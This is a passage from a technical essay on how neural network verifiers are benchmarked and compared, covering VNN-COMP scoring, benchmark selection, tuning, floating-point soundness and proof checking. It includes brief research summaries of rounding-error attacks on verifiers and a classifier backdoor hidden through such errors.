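The top four would finish in the same order without the seven benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN has the maximum score on every remaining benchmark. But CORA would overtake NNV for fifth place, and n2v would overtake Bright for seventh.

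The seven benchmarks account for half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT, although they make up only 29% of the total. They may suit α,β-CROWN, or they may just be harder and so separate strong verifiers from weaker ones. vibecheck, whose developers proposed none of the seven, still scored slightly more on them than α,β-CROWN, which lost points for one wrong answer. That is some evidence that the seven don't favor α,β-CROWN, but vibecheck uses many of the same techniques, so problems that suit one would probably suit the other.

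The team filtered its TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks in the same way as CIFAR-100, by dropping instances that plain CROWN could already prove. This mainly hurts verifiers that have nothing beyond plain CROWN, since α,β-CROWN also has branch and bound, which the remaining instances require. But the filter also removed some instances that α,β-CROWN would have proved easily and rivals with looser bounds would have missed, so its net effect on the ranking is unclear.

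For the transformer benchmark, the team also removed instances where a search had found a violation. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 remaining properties as proven, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The team warns that the filtered benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers because it contains few known violations. The results therefore don't establish whether ACT's additional proofs are correct.

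### Votes and limits on origin

Participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2026 every benchmark got at least one vote, and only six were in the extended track.

Voting stops a single team from filling the main ranking with its own problems. But the voters are also contestants, and a majority could keep out a kind of network that their tools don't support. There was little sign of this in 2026, when the participants voted a traffic-sign benchmark into the regular track, although only three verifiers went on to solve any of its instances.

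The SAT Competition limits the origin of its instances directly. Biere and colleagues wrote in 2023 that at least 75% of the instances in recent years had been new, and that no research group had supplied more than 14 of the 400. The same proportion would have allowed the α,β-CROWN team about 118 instances in 2026, where it had 1,006. The share of new problems is also very different. Fifteen of the 24 regular benchmarks, with 76% of the instances, have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. (Some of them come with a script that can draw new properties for the same networks.)

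A strict limit would be hard to apply in such a small field, where the competing teams proposed 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Publishing the ranking with and without each team's benchmarks would be much easier and would let readers judge how much the ranking depends on them.

### Too easy and too hard

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, about half as many as the winner. More than half of the instances it solved, 823, came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. SuperSimple solved 32% of the regular instances outside safeNLP.

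Two benchmarks leave little room to measure further progress. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances and vibecheck solved 148. On a benchmark that CORA's developers proposed, SuperSimple solved 147 instances and no verifier solved more than 152.

A benchmark can be hard for the baseline and still be too easy for the leading tools. SuperSimple solved only 15 of the 60 instances in LinearizeNN, but nine other verifiers solved all 60. Difficulty can also depend on whether the property holds. On safeNLP, SuperSimple found all 662 known violations but proved only 161 of the 418 properties that the top two proved. Dropping safeNLP because a simple tool solves most of it would remove 257 properties that still distinguish the verifiers.

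*Relusplitter*, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes old instances harder. It rewrites a network as an equivalent one, with the same output for every input, in which more ReLUs are undecided. A small example shows how this is possible. Let x lie in [-1, 1] and let the network compute

y = ReLU(x + 2) - x

The ReLU's input is never negative, so the unit is always on and a verifier can see at once that y = 2. The following network computes the same function:

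y = 2 + ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) - x

Here both ReLUs are undecided. Replacing them with the straight lines that CROWN uses gives an upper bound of 2.5 at best. To prove y ≤ 2.2, a verifier now needs to split at x = 0, which was unnecessary before.

The Relusplitter benchmark has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, based on ACAS Xu and three older benchmarks. The rewritten instances get three times the time limit. In 2026 the benchmark distinguished the mid-ranked tools well, with NeuralSAT and ACT solving 108 instances each, PyRAT 94, Bright 82 and NNV 57. It did not distinguish the top two tools, which both solved all 120.

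Rewriting an instance to make it harder doesn't change the right answer, so if we know the answer to the original, we also know the answer to the harder version. But nobody would train a network with the redundant units this adds. A verifier could do well by detecting and removing them, which would be of little use on ordinary networks.

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark of hard instances, using six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. Those runs alone would take 35 days on one machine, which gives an idea of how much computation complete verification still needs. For each classifier, Kaulen then sampled instances according to α,β-CROWN's running time.

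| α,β-CROWN's running time | Instances per classifier | Total in benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 |

This method, called *stratified sampling*, guarantees a range of difficulty but overrepresents timeouts, which make up 30% of the benchmark and only 5% of the original properties. If the proposer reports how many of the original properties fall into each group, readers can weight the results to estimate how a verifier would do on all 60,000.

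The groups also depend on which instances are hard for α,β-CROWN. Another verifier might quickly solve some of the instances on which α,β-CROWN times out, and fail on instances from the first group. Using the median time of several dissimilar verifiers would reduce this bias, but it would multiply the computation needed to build the benchmark.

### Eight verifiers with their default settings

In the doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), König argues that a competition's single ranking hides how much verifiers complement each other. The study compares eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 41 trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 38 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The 2022 competition used 17 networks for the same kind of robustness problem. König published an earlier version of the study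 with Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn in 2024.

The study tested 100 images per network and gave each run an hour. Every verifier ran with its default settings, because most users can't tune dozens of parameters. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

These are the results of the three GPU verifiers on networks with ReLUs, for one perturbation size. "Only" counts the instances that a verifier solved and the other two did not.

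| Verifier | MNIST, solved of 2,500 | Only | CIFAR-10, solved of 2,500 | Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

BaDNB came last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10, so its ranking in a study that used only one of these datasets would have depended heavily on which one. Rankings also depend on the size of the allowed perturbation. Among the CPU verifiers, Marabou did much worse than most of the others on MNIST when the perturbation was small, but as well as them or better when it was large.

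The "only" columns show what König calls a verifier's *marginal contribution*, the number of instances that the collection could no longer solve without it. This can be misleading when two verifiers solve many of the same instances. Suppose A and B solve the same 60 instances and C solves 10 others. The marginal contributions of A and B are both 0, although removing both would leave 60 instances unsolved. König therefore also reports the *Shapley value*, a verifier's average contribution over every order in which the verifiers could join the collection. In this example it is 30 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN has no marginal contribution but the highest Shapley value of the three verifiers.

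König concludes that the verifiers strongly complement each other, but the evidence is mixed. Combining two verifiers produced useful but small gains. On the CPU, VeriNet and nnenum solved 1,817 MNIST instances with half an hour each, while VeriNet alone solved 1,799 in an hour. On CIFAR-10, the best pair solved 963 and the best single verifier solved 915.

Many of the failures were also unrelated to speed. BaDNB failed on many MNIST instances, either because it didn't support the network or for unexplained technical reasons. α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with undefined errors on some CIFAR-10 networks. The study is therefore good evidence of what a newcomer would have experienced with these programs, but weaker evidence about their methods.

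Adjusting for hardware prices barely changed α,β-CROWN's result on MNIST. To allow for the higher price of GPU machines, König cut the GPU verifiers' time limit by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN then solved 2,245 of the MNIST instances, two fewer than with the original limit.

The thesis also reanalyses the 2022 competition, where α,β-CROWN clearly dominated the other GPU verifiers. König attributes the difference mostly to the competition's smaller and less varied set of networks. Tuning is another possible cause, since the competitors had adapted their tools to the benchmarks, and the comparison can't separate the two. Even in the competition, Marabou solved 36 convolutional network instances that no other verifier solved, although it solved only 122 instances in that category and α,β-CROWN solved 312.

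Of the study's eight verifiers, only α,β-CROWN and nnenum entered in 2026. The regular track now has 467 networks, although three benchmarks account for 304 of them. On 22 of the 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any rival. This suggests that the current tools complement each other less than those in the study, but totals alone aren't enough to confirm it.

### A procedure for choosing instances

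Most of these problems are avoidable if researchers choose the instances before they see any results from their own verifier:

1. Write down which kinds of system and property the claim is about.
2. Collect instances from several independent sources, and limit the share from any one group, including the researchers' own.
3. Draw instances at random from each source and publish the random seed. Vary parameters such as the perturbation size.
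4. Run a simple baseline and a few dissimilar verifiers to see which instances are very easy or very hard.
5. If there are too many easy instances, keep a random sample of them instead of removing them all. Publish the filtering rule, the tools used and the number removed. Keep some instances that no tool can solve, so that later researchers can measure progress.
6. Report results for each benchmark, with proofs and violations counted separately and errors distinguished from timeouts.
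7. Recalculate the ranking without each source in turn, and say whether the order changes.

The last step takes only minutes once the results exist.

### Tuning without fitting the test

Hooker listed tuning among the hardest differences between programs to remove. The neural network competition allows tuning. Developers supply the settings, and several teams choose different ones for each benchmark. NNV's developers, for instance, choose which analysis to run first based on the size of the networks and inputs. The competition therefore measures what a verifier can do when experts tune it, whereas König's study measures what it does for someone who has just installed it. Both are reasonable to measure, but comparing a new tool tuned by its developers with an old one on default settings measures neither.

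Tuning on the test instances also makes a verifier look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 50 equally good settings on 100 instances, and the number solved varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3. The best of the 50 settings will typically solve about seven more instances than the average, but this advantage will disappear on new instances.

One way to limit tuning is to make developers fix their settings before they see the final instances. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition did this. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues state only that developers provided the parameters, and they list "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future competitions. The rule is less effective if the networks are already public. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, new images prevent developers from tuning to particular instances but not to the two networks.

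A stricter method is to hold out whole networks. A researcher with 12 networks could use eight for tuning and keep four for the test. An automatic configurator searches for good settings on the eight tuning networks, with the same computing time for each verifier. The researcher runs each verifier on the four test networks once with its default settings and once with its tuned ones, and reports both results. If tuning helps on the tuning networks but not on the test networks, the settings are overfitted to the tuning networks.

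Researchers have started to apply automatic configuration to the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, cites a paper by Kaulen and Hoos on this, and another by Kaulen, König and Hoos on when to end branch-and-bound runs. A configurator has to try many settings on many instances, and runs that time out take the longest. Stopping runs early when they are unlikely to finish could reduce the compute needed enough for more research groups to tune verifiers.

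NeuralSAT's developers claim that their verifier needs no tuning to run on the competition's wide range of benchmarks. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when it solved 83% as many instances as α,β-CROWN. Both competition reports list the same version of its code. If that is correct, NeuralSAT ran on the new 2026 benchmarks unchanged, which is a demanding test.

The claim means that nobody adjusts NeuralSAT for each benchmark. Its developers may still have chosen the default settings by looking at past competitions, as SAT solver developers routinely do. The results also don't show how much of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT comes from tuning. To find out, someone could run α,β-CROWN with a single configuration on all 24 benchmarks and see how much of the lead remains.

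## Checking that fast answers are correct

A bug can make a verifier faster. Suppose a verifier splits a problem into subproblems, and a bug makes it skip half of them. It finishes in about half the time, and its answer is still right whenever the property holds. On a benchmark where every property holds, the only visible effect is the higher speed. Researchers therefore need to check answers before they compare times, and they need to include false properties in their tests.

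Ignoring rounding also saves time. Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. A verifier can allow for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but that takes extra computation. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, note that the developers of both Reluplex and nnenum chose less reliable arithmetic for efficiency.

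### How a correct proof can fail in practice

A network with one ReLU shows the problem. Let x lie in [0.5, 1] and let the network compute

y = ReLU(x + 33,554,432) - 33,554,432

The property is that y is at least 0.5. In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, so y = x and the property holds. But most networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 33,554,432 (2^25), single precision can represent only multiples of 4, so adding x gives 33,554,432 again and the network outputs 0. The proof is correct for real numbers, but every allowed input violates the property when the network runs in single precision.

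Subtracting the large number before adding x would give the right answer, so the result also depends on the order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't specify this order. Software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose between several algorithms for the same layer. One network file can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different systems. A verifier may also make the opposite error and find a counterexample that disappears when the network runs, as researchers have reported for some competition benchmarks.

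Forcing every system to compute in the same way would help, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this significantly reduces performance and requires substantial engineering work.

### Attacks on verifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), the attacker can choose the input but not the network. The verifier was MIPVerify, which is complete in theory, and the networks were small image classifiers. The attack has three steps:

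1. Darken an image that MIPVerify reports as robust until it is only just robust. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would change the verifier's answer.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed input that comes closest to a wrong classification.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, keeping those that help, until the running network misclassifies it.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. It succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

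| How the layers were computed | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. The attack looks for images at the edge of robustness, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images.

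Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs there. However, Jia and Rinard got false proofs from CROWN too once they could design the network. Verifiers often save time by merging a unit that is always on into the next layer, multiplying the weights in advance. The running network performs these steps separately, so it rounds differently. Jia and Rinard built a network in which this difference changed the answer, and found counterexamples for all five implementations.

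Zombori and colleagues built a network that behaves very differently depending on rounding. It computes ω + 1 - ω for a huge number ω. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify may add the 1 earlier, lose it to rounding and get 0. The verifier then misses a region of inputs that the running network puts in the other class. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

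A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, the typical weight is only about 6.5. When ω was 2^54, between 92% and 99% of the disguised networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, depending on the settings. For larger values, all of them did. The researchers also used the trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier that a bright pixel in the top left corner triggers. Very small changes to the weights defend against this attack, probably because the two large numbers no longer cancel exactly. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

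This attack relies on errors in the verifier's arithmetic, which a sound verifier based on bound propagation avoids. The networks from *No Soundness in the Real World* instead exploit differences in how deployed systems compute. The same network can behave normally on one system and swap its two classes on another. A verifier that analyses only the full-precision model can't detect this, however carefully it rounds.

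### What allowing for rounding costs

More recently, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how much this matters for ordinary networks. It examined a verifier that computes with exact fractions and whose own code is formally proven correct. The verifier calculates a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change, and reports an input as robust if the top class leads by more than the outputs could change within the allowed distance. The limit is pessimistic, so the required lead might be large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

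Murray tested three ordinarily trained networks and found no false results for any test image at the distances people normally use. False results appeared only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the addition in the output layer. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier reported 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust, but a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. After the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, the search found counterexamples for 370 of the images reported as robust, or 7.9%.

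Bugs are therefore probably a bigger concern than rounding in comparisons on ordinary networks. But a proof that ignores rounding provides much less assurance when the network comes from an untrusted source.

A verifier can be sound for the running network if it widens its bounds to allow for rounding. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about (n - 1) × u × S, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding and S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. In the one-ReLU example, n is 3, u is 2^-24 and S is about 2^26, so the error can be as large as 8. A verifier that includes this allowance correctly fails to prove that y is at least 0.5.

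The allowance for rounding error can also prevent valid proofs. Murray built a verifier with such an allowance and compared it with ERAN, another public verifier that accounts for floating point. In single precision, ERAN's GPU version proved almost nothing on four of five networks because its allowance was so large. Murray's verifier proved more than ERAN on four of the five and was over ten times faster. Except on CIFAR-10, it lost few proofs compared with a version that ignored rounding. However, Murray's verifier handles only fully connected networks, and Murray ran the comparison.

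Jia and Rinard warn against the simpler fix of verifying a slightly larger region and assuming that the extra margin covers rounding errors. Nothing guarantees that it does. A better option is a network whose values are all integers. Integer addition is exact unless a number grows too large to store, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result.

### Tests with known answers

To catch bugs, developers need false properties that a verifier can't refute with a quick search. If the search finds a counterexample at once, the verifier never runs the code that produces proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) supplies such properties by training networks to give wrong answers on certain chosen inputs but correct answers on most inputs around them, so that standard searches fail.

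The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It covers several architectures and three kinds of activation function, so it exercises more of a verifier's code than a benchmark with only ReLUs would. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, so a long record of good competition results evidently doesn't rule out errors in a tool's proofs.

The α,β-CROWN team contributed a version of SoundnessBench to the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues state that all its properties are false, so any "proven" answer probably indicates a bug. A verifier that times out on every instance also passes this test, so passing is weak evidence of correctness unless the verifier can prove similar true properties.

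SAT ReLU, the benchmark of converted logical formulas mentioned earlier, also has known answers. One possible way to convert a formula is to give each clause a penalty that is 0 when the clause is true. For the earlier formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)", with a, b and c between 0 and 1, the penalties are

ReLU(1 - a - b) + ReLU(a - b) + ReLU(b - c)

The network also adds each variable's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which penalizes values in between. The total is 0 when all three variables are 1, so the property "the output is at least 0.5" is false, and a verifier that reports it as proven must have a bug. Adding "and not c" to the formula adds c to the total, which then never falls below 1, so the property becomes true.

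These networks look nothing like trained image classifiers, though, so they can't reveal a bug in, say, the code for transformers.

### Judging counterexamples in 2026

Most competition instances have no known answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if its counterexample is valid. The rule for deciding this changed in 2026.

Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the property's conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. For example, if a small network's output y is the absolute value of x, with x in [-1, 1], the largest possible output is 1, so the property that y is at most 1.00005 holds. But if inputs may fall up to 0.0001 outside the range, x = 1.0001 is a valid counterexample, and one tool could prove the property while another refutes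 it.

In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ignored any output the tool submitted and recomputed it by running the ONNX network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, on the processor of the machine type the team had chosen.

| Submitted input | Recomputed output | Result | Refutes other tools' proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the allowed region | Violates the property | Full points | Yes |
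| Within the allowed region | Within 0.0001 of violating it | Full points | No |
| Within the allowed region | Further from violating it | Incorrect | No |
| Outside the allowed region | Any | Incorrect | No |

The tolerance in the second row protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's. It also allows two tools to earn full points for opposite answers. In the example, a tool could submit x = 1, which gives an output of 1 and falls 0.00005 short of violating the property. That tool would earn full points for a wrong answer, and the tool that proved the property would also keep its points.

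The rule also leaves a mismatch, because most verifiers prove properties of the real-number network while the organisers check violations on the floating-point one. In the one-ReLU example, a verifier that correctly proves the real-number property could be penalised for a wrong answer if a rival submits x = 0.75 and ONNX Runtime returns 0. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed environment makes such borderline results reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation.

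The rule also does not check proofs directly, so a wrong "proven" answer earns points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, which is least likely on the hardest instances.

### Proofs that another program can check

SAT solvers can support a claim that a formula has no solution by writing down each clause they learn. In the example with "not c" added, the solver might first learn the clause "b". To check it, a separate program assumes that b is false. The clause "a or b" then forces a to be true, while "not a or b" forces it to be false, so b must be true. With b true, propagation leads to a contradiction. The checker needs only propagation, so it can be much simpler than the solver. But the proof gets a new line for every learned clause, so it can be ten million lines long.

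Producing proofs takes time, so a solver that does it is at a disadvantage in a speed comparison with one that doesn't. The disadvantage isn't always decisive, as rIC3's win over ABC in 2024 shows.

The software competition SV-COMP uses *witnesses*, which give another program enough information to reconstruct the argument. For the loop that adds 1 to both x and y, a useful witness is the fact that x equals y after every round. According to Beyer and Strejček, in the categories that require a witness, a correct answer scores no points unless a separate program, called a validator, confirms it.

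A validator has at most 90 seconds of CPU time to check a violation and five minutes to check a proof. Some categories, including those for memory safety, don't require witnesses for proofs because the formats and validators aren't ready. For proofs in those categories, the organisers just compare the answer with the expected one, which SV-COMP has for every task.

Validators can also be wrong. SV-COMP ranks them, but it isn't known whether most witnesses are correct, so the organisers treat the validators' results as votes. If at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of them agree, the majority verdict becomes the expected result. Validators that share a bug could outvote one that is right, although developers can challenge the outcome.

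For neural networks, Marabou can produce proofs based on *Farkas' lemma*. By this theorem, if no values satisfy a set of linear conditions, some weighted sum of the conditions gives an obvious contradiction. For example, suppose a violation in the earlier absolute-value network needs p + q to be at least 1.5, where p and q are the outputs of its two ReLUs. When x is at least 0, p equals x and q is 0, so x must be at least 1.5. But x is at most 1, and combining these two conditions gives 0 ≥ 0.5. A proof records the weights for each case. The checker can verify them with arithmetic alone, even if finding them took a long search, and it also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

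Marabou's original proof checker was written in C++ and used floating point, so it could make the same rounding errors as the verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a language that also serves as a theorem prover, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that it never accepts a false proof. On two benchmarks, the new checker alone took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking combined.

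This overhead matters less when verifying a few safety-critical properties than in a competition with thousands of instances. Researchers could check a random sample of proofs, or report solving time and checking time separately so that tools with and without proofs remain comparable. Neither is possible for every leading verifier, since Cordeiro and colleagues describe Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, as producing proof certificates. In principle, a tool like α,β-CROWN could record the final slopes and β values for each branch, and a checker could recompute the bounds once without repeating the optimisation.

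Even a perfectly checked Marabou proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. It would correctly confirm that the one-ReLU network's output is at least 0.5, although the network outputs 0 when it is run.

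## Hardware, scoring and results in the neural network verification competition

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020, is the closest thing neural network verification has to a standard test. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it introduced standard file formats and hardware in 2021 and fully automated runs in 2022. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, but the results list 13 tools, probably because groups at Stony Brook and Vanderbilt each entered two. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors also work on an entrant, so it helps that the organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts for anyone to check.

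### One format and three machines

In VNN-COMP, every network comes as an ONNX file and every property as a VNN-LIB file, which states the conditions a counterexample must meet. For example, if the property is that y is at most 1.5 for every x in [-1, 1], the conditions are that x is in that range and y is above 1.5. The property holds if no such x exists. The organisers also ask developers for scripts that install the tool, prepare an instance and run it, so that every tool can be treated the same way.

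Tools can read the same file differently even when they share a format. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers. It can also express properties that involve several networks. Most tools could read most of it and used the old version for anything they didn't support. Gaps in parser support can make a tool lose points for reasons unrelated to its method. Agate's parser, for example, couldn't read strict inequalities.

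The organisers run all tools on machines rented from Amazon. Each team picks one of three machine types, which the organisers say cost the same.

| Machine | Virtual cores | Memory | GPU | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | none |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | nnenum, SobolBox, SuperSimple |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | the other ten |

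Ladner and colleagues list a broader range of machines among the year's improvements, but these three are the same as in 2023.

Equal-cost hardware makes sense for a user who wants as many answers as possible from a fixed budget. Running every tool on the same machine would be simpler but would favour one kind of tool. α,β-CROWN would lose its GPU on the m5, while nnenum would lose half its virtual cores on the g5 and gain a GPU it can't use.

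The weakness of equal cost is that it ties the ranking to Amazon's prices. If Amazon halved the price of its GPU machines, GPU tools could run on twice the hardware, and the ranking could change without any change to the code. Rental prices also matter little to a laboratory that already owns GPUs, or to an engineer who has only a laptop. The choice of machine also makes methods harder to compare, because its effect on the results can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the tools.

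Separate rankings for the two kinds of machine would deal with some of this, but how useful they are depends on who enters, which has changed a lot. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2023 places, and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) gives those for 2024.

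| Year | Places taken on the CPU machine (m5) | Places taken on the GPU machine (g5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 4 |
| 2024 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2025 | 3, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 2026 | 9, 11, 12 | 1 to 8, 10, 13 |

(In 2023 a seventh tool, which handles only one special type of network, ran on a different machine and came last.)

A separate CPU ranking would have compared four strong tools in 2024. In 2026 it would have had three entrants, and SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem, would have won.

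The table is weaker evidence of a GPU advantage than it seems. Marabou came second in 2023 and third in 2024 on the CPU machine, but has since stopped entering. PyRAT came third both before and after it switched from the CPU machine to the GPU machine in 2026. NNV made the same switch in 2025, although only one of its methods uses a GPU, and that method gives only probabilistic guarantees. Its other methods run on the CPU, and the GPU machine has half as many virtual cores as the CPU machine.

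Running the same tool on both machines would be more informative than a second ranking. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and SuperSimple all support both kinds of hardware, so three extra sets of runs would show how much of each tool's score depends on the GPU.

### Time limits and start-up time

A benchmark's proposer sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours per benchmark, so the proposer has to choose between many instances and long limits. The 1,080 instances of safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, get 20 seconds each, while the 18 instances for a very large image classifier get 20 minutes each on average.

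Two of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 exceed the six-hour limit, according to the budgets that Ladner and colleagues list. LinearizeNN has 15 hours for 60 instances, an average of 15 minutes each. The power grid benchmark ml4acopf has 11.5 hours for 69 instances, an average of 10 minutes each. With six hours, the averages would have been about 6 and 5 minutes. The extra time could have helped slower tools in particular.

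Tools also differ in how long they take to start. The organisers run each tool on tiny networks, treat its shortest time as start-up time, and extend its time limits accordingly. In 2026, start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the correction, ACT would have had only about 9 seconds of safeNLP's 20-second limit left for verification.

Subtracting start-up time is sensible when comparing methods, but it can change which tool looks faster. On the first 14 ACAS Xu instances, α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.4 seconds after this correction and vibecheck took 3.3 to 4.4, which makes α,β-CROWN look about twice as fast. But α,β-CROWN takes 5.6 seconds to start, and vibecheck takes 1.7. With start-up time included, α,β-CROWN took 7.1 to 8.0 seconds and vibecheck took 5.0 to 6.1, so vibecheck finished first on all 14. On these instances, someone who checks one property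 at a time would prefer vibecheck, and someone who loads the tool once and checks thousands would prefer α,β-CROWN.

Neither advantage affects the ranking, because the competition gives no points for speed. On the first instance, nnenum took 1 second and NNV took 98, and both earned full points.

### Points and penalties

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it proves the property or finds a violation. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels out fifteen correct ones. An "unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing.

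These rules date from 2023, when Brix and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers and dropped a speed bonus. In 2022 a tool lost 100 points for a wrong answer, and the two fastest tools on each instance earned a small bonus. The results tables still have a column for the fastest tool, but it now contains only zeros. A speed bonus is hard to defend when tools run on different machines and when, as with α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, which tool is faster depends on how the organisers treat start-up time. Without the bonus, a tool also gains nothing by skipping a safety check to save a second.

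The size of the penalty determines when a guess pays off. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, and every error is caught, the expected number of points is

10(1 - q) - 150q = 10 - 160q

This is positive when q is below 6.25%. With the old penalty of 100, the threshold was 9.1%. But a false "proven" answer counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If that happens for half of the false proofs, a guess gains points on average when its chance of being wrong is below 12.5%.

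SobolBox shows that a tool can earn points by guessing, since its "proofs" rest only on samples. In 2026 it earned points for 204 of these "proofs", and only two of its answers were marked wrong. It got the maximum score on two benchmarks, including LinearizeNN. If it had reported only the violations it found, its total would have been about 277 instead of 450.8. Most of the 204 answers are probably right, since sound tools proved just as many properties on the benchmarks where SobolBox did best, but a reader who wants guarantees should not count them as proofs.

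The 2026 tolerance for counterexamples lets two tools earn full points for opposite answers. It seems to have mattered on a cruise-control benchmark in the extended track. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances, proving 34 and reporting violations in 16, while vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Each of those two must have reported a violation in at least one instance that α,β-CROWN proved, yet none of the three tools lost points.

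### The results

The organisers scale each benchmark's scores so that the best tool gets 100 points, then add them up. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so totals from the two years are comparable only as shares of the maximum.

| Tool | 2025 score | Share of 1,600 | 2026 score | Share of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 98% | 2,344.0 | 98% |
| vibecheck | did not enter | | 2,278.6 | 95% |
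| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 77% | 1,813.6 | 76% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 89% | 1,725.5 | 72% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 50% | 1,149.5 | 48% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 62% | 1,055.5 | 44% |

Even the shares are a poor measure of progress. NeuralSAT's share fell by 17 percentage points although its code apparently hadn't changed, so the drop probably comes from new benchmarks, rivals and rules. Such changes could lower an improved tool's share by just as much.

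Much of NeuralSAT's loss comes from safeNLP, where it solved 963 instances but scored zero. The organisers marked 86 of its other answers as wrong, and the 12,900-point penalty brought its total to -3,270. They count negative benchmark totals as 0. The best tools found 662 violations on this benchmark. NeuralSAT's 573 accepted violations and 86 wrong answers add up to 659, which suggests that its verdicts may have been almost entirely right and that it found real violations but submitted counterexamples that failed the stricter 2026 checks.

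If those 86 answers had received zero points, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP. Its total would have been 1,814.7, about one point more than PyRAT's, and it would have come third.

### What the scaling rewards

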